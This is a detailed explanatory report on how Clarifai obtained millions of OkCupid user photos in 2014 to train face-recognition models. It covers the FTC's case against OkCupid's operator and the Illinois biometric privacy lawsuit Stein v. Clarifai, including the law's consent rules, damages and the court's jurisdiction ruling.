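# Clarifai's use of OkCupid photos for face recognition, and the lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law

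## How OkCupid photos reached Clarifai in 2014 and what they trained

In September 2014 Clarifai, a New York image-recognition software company, obtained nearly three million photos of users of the dating site OkCupid and later used them to train face-recognition models. Nobody told the users. The New York Times disclosed the transfer in July 2019, and an OkCupid user in Illinois then sued Clarifai under the state's biometric privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, investigated OkCupid and settled with it in March 2026. The following month Clarifai reported deleting the photos and the models, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

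Most of the detail about the transfer comes from two legal documents, neither of which is a verdict. The first is the *Opinion and Order* of 16 March 2021, in which Judge Sara Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the Illinois lawsuit. She was deciding only whether her court had power over Clarifai, and at that stage a judge resolves conflicts of fact in the plaintiff's favour, so parts of her account are the plaintiff's version. The second is the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed against OkCupid's operator and a sister company. It consists of allegations, which the defendants neither admitted nor denied in the accompanying settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026).

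### The companies and the investor ties

Matthew Zeiler, who had a doctorate in computer vision from New York University, founded Clarifai in 2013 after taking the top five places in that year's ImageNet contest for software that identifies what is in a picture. In LDV Capital's *Partnering With Matthew Zeiler And The Clarifai Team*, one of Clarifai's first backers recalled that the company was just Zeiler and Adam Berenzweig when the backer met Zeiler in early 2014. LDV invested that summer, alongside Google Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures and Nvidia, and Clarifai asked OkCupid for photos within months.

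Four friends who had built OkCupid together in college founded it in 2001. Humor Rainbow, the company that operates it, was bought in 2011 by Match, which also owns Tinder and Hinge. One founder stayed on as Humor Rainbow's president, and another left to run Match Group, LLC, a Match subsidiary. The FTC alleges that all four founders, including those two, had invested in Clarifai, and that Humor Rainbow handed over the data because of those investments.

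Judge Ellis described the financial tie differently, identifying the investor as Corazon, a Chicago venture capital fund whose principals included two OkCupid founders, Sam Yagan and Max Krohn. FinSMEs' *Clarifai Raises $10M in Series A Venture Capital Funding* (2015) lists Corazon among the participants in Clarifai's $10 million funding round of April 2015. R/GA Ventures counted Corazon among the existing investors, so it had put money in before that round, though how long before is unclear. R/GA Ventures also put Clarifai's total funding at $11.25 million, which means the company had raised only about $1.25 million before the round. As an early shareholder in such a small company, Corazon had an interest in seeing Clarifai's models improve.

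### The request and the transfer

In a 2014 email quoted by Reuters, Zeiler told Krohn that Clarifai was collecting data and had just realised that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". The FTC dates the request to September and says it was for large datasets of OkCupid photos.

According to the FTC, Humor Rainbow responded by giving Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location information for each user. Humor Rainbow's president and chief technology officer were directly involved. Clarifai paid nothing and did no work in return. The FTC alleges that Humor Rainbow signed no formal agreement and set no restrictions on what Clarifai could do with the photos and information. If so, Clarifai had no contractual duty to keep the photos secure, use them for only one purpose, or eventually delete them.

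It is unclear how many people the photos showed. The FTC refers to nearly three million photos and to the personal data of "millions" of users, but both can be true only if the average user contributed fewer than one and a half photos. Jordan Stein, the plaintiff in Illinois, had uploaded about five. If that was typical, the photos would have shown about 600,000 people.

Judge Ellis described the transfer differently from the FTC. She wrote that the evidence the two sides exchanged in her case showed that Zeiler approached Krohn, who "eventually" supplied the data from a personal email account. Neither she nor the FTC explains how three million photos were sent by email, but Krohn presumably sent a link or a login. Her opinion does not mention Humor Rainbow's president or chief technology officer, and the FTC does not mention Corazon or the personal account, or name the founder who received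 Zeiler's email.

The two accounts can both be true, since Krohn could have sent the message from a private account after the company's officers had arranged the access. They differ largely because the two proceedings addressed different questions. Stein needed to link Clarifai's conduct to Illinois, and her case focused on Corazon because the Chicago fund was the best link available. Ellis found no basis for thinking that Krohn had acted on Corazon's behalf. The FTC needed to show that Humor Rainbow had broken its own promises, so the acts of Humor Rainbow's officers mattered most to its case. Zeiler's version is closer to the FTC's than to Stein's. Global Dating Insights' *AI Company Clarifai Hit With Lawsuit Over OkCupid “Face Database”* reported that he insisted OkCupid's founders had granted the access.

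Clarifai told the Illinois court that it did not know where the OkCupid users lived, and Judge Ellis relied on that statement, which Stein had not rebutted. The FTC, however, alleges that Clarifai received each user's location information along with the photos. Clarifai may have received the locations and never looked at them, or the data may have been too coarse to be useful. But if the allegation is true, Clarifai's statement to the court looks much less reliable than it did in 2021.

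### What the 2014 privacy policy allowed

OkCupid promised users that it would share their personal information only as its privacy policy described, or "when we inform you and give you an opportunity to opt out". According to the FTC, the policy allowed sharing with service providers, business partners and other businesses in the same corporate family, and when the law required it.

A service provider is a firm that does work for the site, such as a hosting company. The FTC alleges that Clarifai never provided any service to Humor Rainbow or on OkCupid's behalf.

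"Business partner" is the loosest of the terms, and the one OkCupid could most easily have argued covered Clarifai. An OkCupid spokeswoman later said that Clarifai had contacted the site in 2014 about collaborating on artificial intelligence and facial recognition. But a proposal to collaborate is not a partnership, and the FTC alleges that the two companies had no business relationship. Clarifai told Judge Ellis much the same. It was trying to show that it had few ties to Illinois, but its statement still undercuts any claim that it was OkCupid's business partner.

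The corporate family meant Match and its other businesses. Clarifai was not one of them, and the founders' investments tied it to individuals, not to OkCupid. The policy's reference to legal obligations was meant for subpoenas, court orders and investigations, whereas Zeiler had emailed a request for data.

The remaining category is notice with a chance to opt out, and the FTC alleges that users got neither, in 2014 or afterwards. On these facts, no category fits. A possible weakness in the argument is that the FTC does not quote any definition of "business partners" from the policy, and because it settled, OkCupid never had to offer one.

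### How photos train a face model

Face software first finds each face in a photo. Google's *Face Detection*, a published description of one model that does this, lists the model's output as the coordinates of a box around each face, up to 34 landmark points, the angles at which the head is turned, and confidence scores. This output doesn't indicate the person's identity or age. The software then crops the photo to the box and passes the crop to the next stage.

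To recognise a person, the software computes a face template, a set of numbers derived from the geometry of the face, and can compare it with other templates. Stein's *Class Action Complaint* (2020) describes the usual way to train a model to do this. The model receives three photos at a time, two of the same person (the anchor and the positive sample) and one of somebody else (the negative sample). It computes a template for each, and training adjusts the model so that the anchor's template is closer to the positive sample's than to the negative sample's.

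Write d(A, P) for the distance between the anchor and the positive sample and d(A, N) for the distance between the anchor and the negative sample. Engineers commonly define the error on one set of three as

max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m),

where m is a small safety margin. Suppose that two photos of the same woman come out 0.9 apart, that a stranger's photo lies 0.7 from the first of them, and that m is 0.2. The error is 0.4, and the training procedure changes the model's internal settings slightly to reduce it. Once the stranger is farther away than the second photo of the woman by at least the margin, the error is zero and that set has nothing more to teach. After millions of such rounds, with photos of thousands of people, the model can compute a usable template for a face that was not in the training set.

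The method requires knowing which photos show the same person. Dating profiles help because users tend to upload several pictures of themselves to one account. They help less if Clarifai received little more than one photo per user, as the FTC's figures suggest when taken literally.

Estimating age, sex or race is a separate task that needs a different kind of label. The model takes the cropped face and scores each category on a fixed list, and training adjusts the model to bring its scores closer to the correct answer for each photo. Clarifai's *New Demographics Workflow for Age, Race and Gender Classification* (2020) describes a version of what the company calls its demographic model, with nine age brackets from 0–2 to 70 and over, two categories of gender appearance and seven of racial appearance. The demographic information from OkCupid could have supplied the correct answers for training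 such a model at no cost, but the FTC does not list the fields that Humor Rainbow shared or allege that Clarifai used them as labels. Neither kind of training appears to need a user's location.

A demographics model might describe a face as "thirties, feminine, East Asian", which fits millions of people and so doesn't identify anyone. A face recognition model produces a template, which can single out one person, but only when someone holds another template of the same face with a name attached. Clarifai has offered both, and it advertises its demographics models beside a service that uses features such as the distance between the eyes and the contour of the cheekbones to decide whether several faces belong to one person. Press reports often call both "facial recognition", so it can be difficult to tell which one a report is about.

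The phrase "face database", which recurs throughout the Illinois case, is also ambiguous. It could mean a gallery that customers search to identify people by their faces, or a collection of pictures used for training. Stein's complaint describes a training collection, alleging that Clarifai built the database to develop and train its algorithms.

### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence that Clarifai trained face-recognition models on the photos now comes from the company itself. In April 2026, according to Reuters, Clarifai said it had deleted the three million photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them. It told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted "any" such models, and it did not answer Reuters' questions about how many there had been or how long they were in use. The FTC had suspected this use for years. In 2022 it was working from information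 that Clarifai had put the photos and user data into a face database for training, according to Privacy World's *Following Court Win on BIPA Claims, FTC Ramps Up Investigation* (2022). The FTC's 2026 complaint does not mention the training, probably because the case did not need it. If OkCupid promised not to share the photos, sharing them broke that promise regardless of what Clarifai did next.

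Other claims remain allegations. Stein alleged that Clarifai scanned the geometry of every face in the database's photos, created thousands of templates, and sold the resulting technology. Judge Ellis repeated the claim about templates in her background section, but she accepted it for the purposes of the motion and had not tested it. Processing nearly three million photos this way would have produced millions of templates, so either "thousands" is a loose figure or Clarifai used only some of the photos.

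Stein had an OkCupid account when Clarifai obtained the photos, so she inferred that hers were among them. That follows only if Clarifai received every user's photos, which the FTC does not allege.

Ellis described Clarifai's demographic model as one of the company's products but did not connect it to the OkCupid photos, and the FTC does not mention it. The connection comes from a press report, Global Dating Insights' *Artificial Intelligence Company That Used OkCupid Images Has Lawsuit Dismissed*, which said Clarifai used the images to build technology for identifying a person's age, sex and race. Whatever data the earlier versions used, Clarifai announced in September 2020 that it had rebuilt the model on an "entirely new and expanded dataset", saying that much of the available training data leaned heavily towards white faces. It did not say where the new pictures came from.

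## The 2019 disclosure, the objections and the companies' answers

The New York Times published its article on 13 July 2019, almost five years after the transfer. According to Judge Ellis's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the article revealed that Clarifai had built its face database from OkCupid profile pictures. It also revealed that Clarifai had signed an agreement with a large social media company to train face-recognition algorithms on that company's users' images.

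Clarifai's founder, Zeiler, told the Times that the company "had built a face database with images from OkCupid", according to MediaPost's *OKCupid Gave User Photos To Facial Recognition Company, FTC Charges*. A trade report by Harvey, *OkCupid Profiles Reportedly Used to Train Facial Recognition Algorithms*, adds that Zeiler said OkCupid's founders had given him access and had invested in Clarifai. The access and the investment, the two most awkward facts for OkCupid, were therefore public from the first day.

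Besides OkCupid, Harvey mentions MS Celeb, a Microsoft collection of more than 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, and cameras that had photographed passers-by in public places. The OkCupid photos stood out because they came from a company that had promised its users not to share them in this way.

### OkCupid's denials and the FTC's account

The OkCupid spokeswoman who told the Times about Clarifai approaching the company in 2014 also said that OkCupid "did not enter into any commercial agreement" and had no current relationship with Clarifai. Match denied a commercial agreement too, according to Biometric Update's *Match.com wants FTC court proceedings over users biometric data privacy kept quiet*. The Times, as quoted by MediaPost, noted that the spokeswoman "did not address" whether Clarifai had obtained the photos without OkCupid's consent.

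After Stein sued Clarifai in 2020, OkCupid's communications officer, Michael Kaye, repeated this sentence almost word for word to Bloomberg Law. Global Dating Insights reprinted it and also wrote that nobody knew how many images Clarifai had "scraped" from the site. Scraping means copying pages without the owner's help, and OkCupid's statement had not ruled this out.

According to the FTC, OkCupid went further with users who wrote in to ask, telling them that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai "is false".

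According to the FTC, Match and Humor Rainbow learned that the article was coming, and executives throughout both companies prepared a statement that obscured OkCupid's relationship with Clarifai and what had happened. The FTC describes this as part of an effort since September 2014 to conceal the sharing.

The FTC also says that OkCupid and Clarifai had no formal agreement, so the press statement's phrase "no commercial agreement" appears to be literally true. The FTC objects that the statement didn't mention that Humor Rainbow had given Clarifai the photos anyway. The denial also made it harder for OkCupid to call Clarifai a "business partner" under its privacy policy.

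The FTC describes the statement as denying any assistance to Clarifai, which is broader than anything the press quoted. The full statement may have gone further than the published parts, or the FTC may be reading those parts uncharitably.

In its message to users, however, OkCupid said it had not released their information to Clarifai, which directly contradicts the FTC's allegation that it had. The alleged involvement of Humor Rainbow's president and chief technology officer makes it hard to argue that Krohn, using his personal email account, released the data and the company did not. Even if that were true, the answer would have misled users who asked, since they presumably wanted to know whether Clarifai had their photos.

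The companies settled, so the FTC never had to prove its version of events. In 2026 an OkCupid spokesperson told the press that the alleged conduct "does not reflect how OkCupid operates today" and that the company admitted no wrongdoing. In the remarks MediaPost quotes, the spokesperson did not repeat the claim that OkCupid had released nothing.

### Consent and the founders' stake

Stein objected that Clarifai had never told her it was using her pictures. She had uploaded them in 2013 to make a dating profile, and she learned from the Times that Clarifai was using them.

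Seven weeks before the article appeared, Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, told Congress that companies sometimes collect face data for one purpose and reuse it for another without notice (Buolamwini, 2019, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*). Her example was Ever, a photo storage app, rather than OkCupid. Ever moved into face recognition four years after its founding and did not explicitly tell customers that it was training on their faces. She wanted Congress to require explicit opt-in consent.

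A defender of Clarifai could argue that people post profile photos for strangers to look at, that training does not publish the photos or attach names to them, and that five pictures among three million make almost no difference to the finished model. All of this is probably true, but it shows only that the harm to each person was small, not that anyone agreed to the use of their photos.

IBM ran into the same difficulty, although it had a stronger claim to permission. *Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”* (Xiang, 2022) recounts how IBM researchers built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photos. The photos carried Creative Commons licences, which settled the copyright question, but people in the photos had never consented to face-recognition training, and some sued companies that used the dataset. OkCupid's users had not granted Clarifai such a licence, and OkCupid had promised them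 a chance to opt out.

The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) also claims that models trained on dating photos carry different risks from models trained on publicly available images. This seems doubtful, because a face model does the same thing whichever photos it was trained on. The difference is in what people expected when they uploaded the photos, which is a matter of consent.

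Clarifai could also say that the law mostly allowed what it did. Most states had no law like the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which had required notice and written consent since 2008. Buolamwini herself told Congress that nothing in the United States stopped private companies from collecting face data without consent, though that was too sweeping given the Illinois law.

The founders' stake in Clarifai raises a separate concern about who was making decisions for users. If the FTC is right about why Humor Rainbow shared the data, people who stood to gain from Clarifai's success gave it a Match subsidiary's valuable data about millions of users.

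The reply is that investors often help the start-ups they back, that Zeiler spoke openly about the investment, and that nobody paid for the photos. But the lack of payment strengthens the conflict-of-interest objection, because a sale would at least have brought OkCupid some revenue, whereas a gift could benefit the founders through their shares without benefiting OkCupid. Still, the stake is little more than evidence of motive. The FTC does not give its size, and a founder with no shares might have agreed to the same emailed request. The FTC also did not charge the conflict of interest as a violation in itself. Humor Rainbow would have broken the same promise to users if it had given the photos to a company in which no founder had invested.

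### Surveillance

Harvey's account of the Times article also connects the photos to Clarifai's demographic model. Such a model cannot identify individuals, but Buolamwini argued that this kind of software can still do harm, because police can use it to profile people and put some groups at greater risk of unjustified stops. She cited a report that IBM had used New York police footage to develop tools for searching video by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair. Police could use such tools to search for dark-skinned men without knowing their names.

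Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech* quotes the 2019 interview with Zeiler, which reported that Clarifai would sell face recognition to foreign governments, military operations and police departments "provided the circumstances were right". This indicates what the company was willing to do, but it does not support the newspaper's further suggestion that governments and police around the world are using a tool trained on the OkCupid photos. Reuters reports that Clarifai has contracted with the US military, but does not connect those contracts to models trained on the photos.

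A good reply to the objection is that checking for racial bias requires some record of race. Xiang points out that nobody can tell whether a training set is diverse without demographic categories and labels for the people in it. Software that estimates those labels could help an auditor discover that a product fails on dark-skinned women. But the same software works equally well for the police, and its maker controls how it is used only through its choice of customers.

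Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, gave another reason to take little comfort from the distinction between describing people and identifying them. She told Congress in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2020) that companies often sell facial analysis as an add-on to face recognition. A customer who buys both from a company like Clarifai can select people by apparent race and then look up who they are.

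### Withdrawing from a trained model

Deleting a profile photo from OkCupid does not change a model already trained on it. The model contains no separate copy of the photo that an engineer could remove, only settings adjusted using millions of photos together.

Douglas Farrar, a former director of public affairs at the FTC, complained in The New Republic's *Trump’s FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* (2026) that Clarifai still had the images and had "already used them to train their facial recognition models".

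A company can delete the whole model and train a new one without the disputed photos. The FTC had already proposed this remedy for Everalbum, the developer of Ever. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* said the order to delete the models was as significant as the order to obtain consent in future. Clarifai reported doing the same in April 2026.

Withdrawal is possible, but only for all users at once and only when the company agrees or a regulator insists. It came eleven and a half years after the transfer, no individual user could have obtained it by asking, and it may be incomplete. Clarifai told Representative Trahan's office that it had not shared the data with third parties, according to Reuters, but that assurance does not cover the models. Engineers often start a new model from the settings of an old one, so the new model keeps much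 of what the old one learned. The Next Web notes that nobody outside the company knows whether licensed or derived versions survive.

### Whether less biased software justifies the use

The most serious defence of collecting photos like these is that face software makes more mistakes on some groups than on others, and varied photos help correct this. *Origins and Endpoints*, a study of face datasets, describes researchers building more diverse collections for this reason and companies pledging to train on more faces from the groups they had neglected. Clarifai cited the same problem when it rebuilt its demographic model in 2020.

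Xiang, who leads AI ethics at Sony, points out that people whose faces are missing from the training data are not safer from surveillance, because the police use the software on them anyway and it misidentifies them. She was writing about the whole field, not about Clarifai. Nijeer Parks, a Black man, spent ten days in jail in 2019 after a faulty match and paid close to $5,000 to defend himself before the case was dismissed.

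The link between uneven data and uneven errors follows from how training works. Training reduces the average error over all the photos, so a group with more photos has more influence on the result. Buolamwini reproduced IBM's figures for seven prominent face datasets, in which darker-skinned people made up between 5.4 and 35.6 percent of the faces. In two of them the share was 18 percent, which makes the average error

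0.82 × (error on lighter faces) + 0.18 × (error on darker faces).

Suppose an adjustment to the model would lower the error on lighter faces by one percentage point and raise the error on darker faces by four. The average error would fall by 0.82 − 0.72 = 0.10 points, so training would favour the adjustment. If the two groups were the same size, the average error would rise by 1.5 points, and training would disfavour the adjustment.

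A face recognition model gets better at telling people apart by training on different people who look alike. If the training set contains few darker-skinned people, the model gets little training in telling them apart, and their face templates can end up bunched together. Software typically declares a match when two templates are closer than a fixed distance, so that group gets more false matches.

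In a 2018 audit of commercial software that classified faces as male or female, Buolamwini and a colleague found error rates of up to 47 percent for women with the darkest skin, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The rate for white men was below 1 percent. Some of the companies later improved their results and publicly credited better training data, but the products still did worst on women of colour when Buolamwini and her colleagues tested them again.

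Better data therefore reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. Lighting and cameras may cause part of what remains. Buolamwini cites a government-backed test of eleven commercial systems in which how much light a person's skin reflects affected accuracy more than any other trait examined.

Whether the OkCupid photos helped is much less clear. Neither the FTC nor Judge Ellis gives a racial breakdown of them, and in his email to Krohn, Zeiler was enthusiastic about the quantity of the data, not its balance. Three million more photos with the usual skew would not change the weights in the formula, though the model would still have more photos of darker faces to train on. A dating site is also a poor source of photos for some of the groups that need attention. Buolamwini cites a federal audit from April 2019 that found lower accuracy for people under 17 and over 71, but OkCupid does not admit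 children and presumably has few users in their seventies.

Even if the photos did make Clarifai's software fairer, the benefit would go to the people it later examined, and would not mean that OkCupid's users had agreed to the use of their photos. Medical researchers likewise need varied volunteers for drug trials, but must still get each person's consent.

Asking people's permission is especially important because those who would gain from greater accuracy may not want it. Whittaker argued that even perfectly accurate face recognition would not end abuse or discriminatory use, and she quoted the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who called the technology "incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets". A Black OkCupid user might reasonably want fewer false arrests like Parks's and also refuse to help build software that the police could use in her neighbourhood.

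Defenders can answer that getting consent from so many people is impractical. Xiang acknowledges the difficulty but does not think it is impossible to build large, diverse collections with informed consent. Getting consent would have been easier for OkCupid than for most, since it could contact the people in the photos through their accounts, and its privacy policy already promised to tell them and let them opt out.

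## The class action Stein v. Clarifai

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, lets people sue a company for a fixed sum if it ignores the law's consent rules, without having to prove that they lost money.

Jordan Stein's complaint in *Stein v. Clarifai, Inc* traces Illinois's biometric privacy law to the late 2007 bankruptcy of Pay by Touch, which had supplied biometric scanners to Illinois retailers. Legislators feared that the bankruptcy would put shoppers' biometric records up for sale. They noted in the law that people can change a stolen social security number but not their biometrics.

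### The duties Clarifai allegedly broke

Stein relied on three parts of section 15 of the law.

Under Section 15(b), before a company collects or otherwise obtains someone's biometric data, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, state the purpose and how long it will keep the data, and receive a written release. This is stricter than OkCupid's promise to tell users and let them opt out, because under BIPA a user who ignores the notice has not consented. Stein alleged that Clarifai had told Illinois users nothing and obtained no releases.

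Section 15(a) requires a company that holds biometric data to publish a schedule for destroying it. The company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The three-year rule is hard to apply to Clarifai because OkCupid's users had never interacted with it. Stein alleged that Clarifai had no policy for destroying the data when it collected it.

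Section 15(c) forbids a company to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" a person's biometric data, even if the person consents. Stein alleged that Clarifai profited from people's face templates by training software on them and selling the software, not that it sold the templates themselves. Clarifai could have replied that its customers bought a finished model and never received anyone's biometric data. The words "otherwise profit" are broad enough to make Stein's reading plausible, but her case ended before a judge considered it.

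She added a claim of unjust enrichment, a general legal claim that a defendant has unfairly kept a benefit at the plaintiff's expense.

### Why a face scan counts and a photograph does not

BIPA's list of biometric identifiers includes a "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs, so receiving three million photos from OkCupid did not in itself break the law. The alleged violation occurred when Clarifai's software measured the faces and computed templates.

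The law also protects "biometric information", meaning information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, unless it derives from something on the excluded list. A defendant can argue that the law doesn't cover a template computed from a photograph, because the template derives from an excluded item. But the exclusion for derived material appears only in the definition of biometric information. A scan of face geometry is itself an identifier, and the definition of an identifier does not require the software to scan a living person.

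The court handling the combined lawsuits against Clearview AI, which sells access to a face-recognition database, rejected the photograph defence at an early stage. According to Cahoy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*, the court relied on earlier Illinois cases that distinguished a photograph from the facial geometry extracted from it. Clarifai did not list this defence among its grounds for dismissal.

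A newer defence might have served Clarifai better. In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms*. A client alert by Kogan, Eisen and colleagues quotes its holding that face scans "are not covered by BIPA if they cannot identify a person". Ferrero (2025) explains in *Identifiable to Whom?* that the plaintiff lost because Meta could not have used its scan to identify him. Clarifai could argue the same about templates it made only for training, if it held no names to go with them. Stein could answer that a template is useful because it can pick out the same face in another photo, and that her dating profile could supply the name. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in Illinois or Delaware, where Stein sued.

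### What a violation costs

BIPA sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual loss if that is greater. A winning plaintiff can also recover legal costs and ask for an injunction.

For years, a company's potential damages under the Illinois law depended heavily on how courts counted violations. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises every time a company collects or transmits a person's biometric data. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), the court recognised the risk of "annihilative liability" and left that problem to the legislature. Training a face model could be close to the worst case under this rule, because the software may compute a template from the same photo many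 times.

The legislature amended the law in August 2024. A company that repeatedly obtains the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation of section 15(b), and the person can recover at most once for it.

On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that this limit also applies to lawsuits that were pending when the amendment passed. Illinois applies changes in remedies retroactively, but not changes in substantive duties. The court reasoned that the legislature had changed only the section on damages, not the duties in section 15. It also stressed that judges have discretion over BIPA damages, so a court may award less than the statutory sums but not more.

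Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* describes a single plaintiff in *Clay* who could have claimed up to $7.5 million for 1,500 scans. It also notes that several Illinois state courts had refused to apply the amendment retroactively. A federal court's reading of an Illinois statute does not bind state courts, so they could still rule differently on retroactivity.

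Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10,000 Illinois users won a class action against Clarifai under section 15(b), and that Clarifai had scanned five photos of each of them once. Counting every scan, the maximum for negligence would be

10,000 × 5 × $1,000 = $50 million,

and for recklessness $250 million. With one recovery per person, the maximum falls to $10 million for negligence and $50 million for recklessness. Even $10 million is nearly as much as Clarifai had raised from investors by April 2015.

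The amendment's single-recovery rule covers section 15(b) and section 15(d), which governs disclosure, but not sections 15(a) and 15(c). Stein sought separate damages under each of the three sections she invoked. If a court allowed one award per section, the maximum for the hypothetical class would triple, to $30 million or $150 million.

She alleged that the real class had more than 60,000 members. This may be too high. If the photos showed about 600,000 people, 60,000 would be a tenth of them, but only about 4 percent of Americans live in Illinois. If most users contributed only a photo or two, though, 60,000 is quite possible.

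Claims can still be enormous when damages are counted per person rather than per scan, if the class is large enough. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reported that a BIPA class action worth up to $32.5 billion could proceed after the Seventh Circuit turned down Apple's appeal. At $5,000 per person, that sum corresponds to 6.5 million people.

### From Cook County to federal court

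Stein filed her lawsuit on 13 February 2020 in the Circuit Court of Cook County, which covers Chicago. She wanted to represent all Illinois residents whose face scans Clarifai had obtained in the previous five years. She asked the court to award damages and to make Clarifai destroy the residents' biometric identifiers and hand over its profits from them. She did not specifically ask for the models to be destroyed.

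To support the higher damages, she alleged that Clarifai had acted intentionally or recklessly. Much of her evidence was an open letter that Liz O'Sullivan, the employee who managed the face database, had posted on the company's message board in January 2019. O'Sullivan wrote that staff had recently been "asked to download data from cameras whose owners haven't given consent", and described rumours that photos used for another model were stolen from a stock photo site. She also wrote that Clarifai had nearly released a version of its face recognition that made 10 percent more errors on people with dark skin.

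The letter is damaging evidence of how Clarifai treated consent in 2019. It is weaker evidence about the OkCupid photos, because Clarifai had obtained them more than four years earlier and the quoted passages do not mention them. Still, a company whose business was building face templates would struggle to explain why it had never checked BIPA, which had been in force since 2008.

The case reached the federal court in Chicago on 23 March 2020, according to Law360's *Stein v. Clarifai, Inc* (2020). Only a defendant can move a lawsuit from state to federal court, so Clarifai chose the move. It then asked Judge Sara Ellis to dismiss the case, arguing chiefly that her court lacked personal jurisdiction, meaning power over Clarifai. The change of court made little difference to that question, since in a case like this a federal court has power over a defendant only if the state's own courts would.

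Before the ruling, the two sides exchanged evidence on Clarifai's ties to Illinois and filed much of it under seal. The account of Krohn's email and the figures for Clarifai's Illinois sales come from this evidence.

### Why the ties to Illinois fell short

Clarifai is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in New York. It had no office, employees or property in Illinois, and Stein did not argue that it could be sued there for any claim at all. So she had to show that Clarifai had aimed the conduct she was suing over at Illinois. Ellis asked whether Clarifai had acted intentionally, had expressly aimed its conduct at the state, and had known that the injury would occur there.

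Stein's main argument was that the photos came from Chicago, because Krohn was a principal of Corazon, the investment fund based there. But nothing showed that he had sent them on Corazon's behalf, and Clarifai said he lived in New York or New Jersey. The only remaining link to Illinois was Corazon's investment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois treated it as irrelevant, because a defendant's relationship with an Illinois investor does not show that the defendant collected anyone's face data in the state.

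Stein's own residence in Illinois did not establish jurisdiction either. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a plaintiff's living in a state is not enough to connect the defendant to it. Stein also had not rebutted Clarifai's statements that it did not know where the users lived and did no training in Illinois.

Even the FTC's later allegation that Clarifai received users' locations might not have saved Stein's case. Ellis cited an earlier decision in Facebook's favour that relied on the difference between knowing that some people in a huge collection live in Illinois and targeting the state. Facebook allegedly scanned every photo that users uploaded, wherever they lived, and the court took this as evidence that it was not targeting Illinois. Under this reasoning, the more indiscriminately a company collects faces, the harder it is for people to sue it in their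 own state.

Stein also pointed to Clarifai's sales. Since May 2018 two Illinois customers had used the demographic model as many as 58 times. Clarifai charged $1.20 per 1,000 operations. (The opinion prints "$1,000 operations", evidently a slip.) Its revenue was therefore

58 × $1.20 ÷ 1,000 = $0.0696,

or about seven cents.

A small sum does not automatically defeat jurisdiction. Stein relied on *Illinois v. Hemi*, in which one Illinois buyer had been enough for jurisdiction. Ellis compared Stein's evidence with that case and several others.

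| Case | Defendant's ties to Illinois | Enough for jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|
| *Stein v. Clarifai* | 58 uses of a model by two customers, worth seven cents | No |
| *Illinois v. Hemi* | 300 packs of cigarettes sold to one resident, by a seller that refused orders from some other states | Yes |
| *Curry v. Revolution Labs* | Online sales to 767 customers in the state | Yes |
| *Mutnick v. Clearview AI* | Sales of biometric information to Illinois bodies, plus marketing to the Illinois Secretary of State and a contract negotiated with that office | Yes |
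| *be2 v. Ivanov* | Twenty residents with accounts on a website | No |

Hemi had chosen to keep selling to Illinois while closing its sales to other states, so even a single customer there reflected a deliberate decision. Revolution Labs made no such choice, but its hundreds of Illinois customers showed that it was serving the market there. Clarifai's website was available in Illinois as it was elsewhere, and two people in Illinois used it, so Clarifai had neither made a deliberate choice about the state nor done a large volume of business there.

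*Mutnick* is the closest comparison because it was a BIPA case about face recognition. Clearview had sought a state official as a customer for its face database. Its Illinois business also involved the technology at issue in the lawsuit, whereas Clarifai's two customers had bought a model that describes faces without naming them. Stein had no evidence that this model was built from her photos. Even if Clarifai had earned a few thousand dollars from it in Illinois, she would still have needed to connect the sales to the use of her face.

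On 16 March 2021 Ellis dismissed the case without prejudice. She did not decide whether Clarifai had broken the law, and Stein remained free to sue elsewhere. The decision seems right given the evidence before her. Clarifai could not rely on the same rule if it were sued in its home states.

### The defences the judge did not reach

Clarifai had three other arguments. The least important was that the unjust enrichment claim merely repeated the BIPA claims. Accepting that argument would have left the BIPA claims in place.

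The most important defense was that BIPA does not apply to conduct outside Illinois. This is a separate question from personal jurisdiction. A court in New York or Delaware has power over Clarifai, but it must still decide whether an Illinois statute governs what Clarifai did. Illinois courts presume that the state's laws apply only within Illinois unless the legislature says otherwise. BIPA contains no such statement, so courts ask whether the relevant events happened primarily and substantially in Illinois.

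Stein could point out that she lived in Chicago, uploaded her photos from devices in Illinois and should have been given notice there but was not. Clarifai could reply that uploading photos to OkCupid in 2013 had nothing to do with Clarifai. It could add that any violation lay in scanning faces and training models, and that by its unrebutted account it did no training in Illinois.

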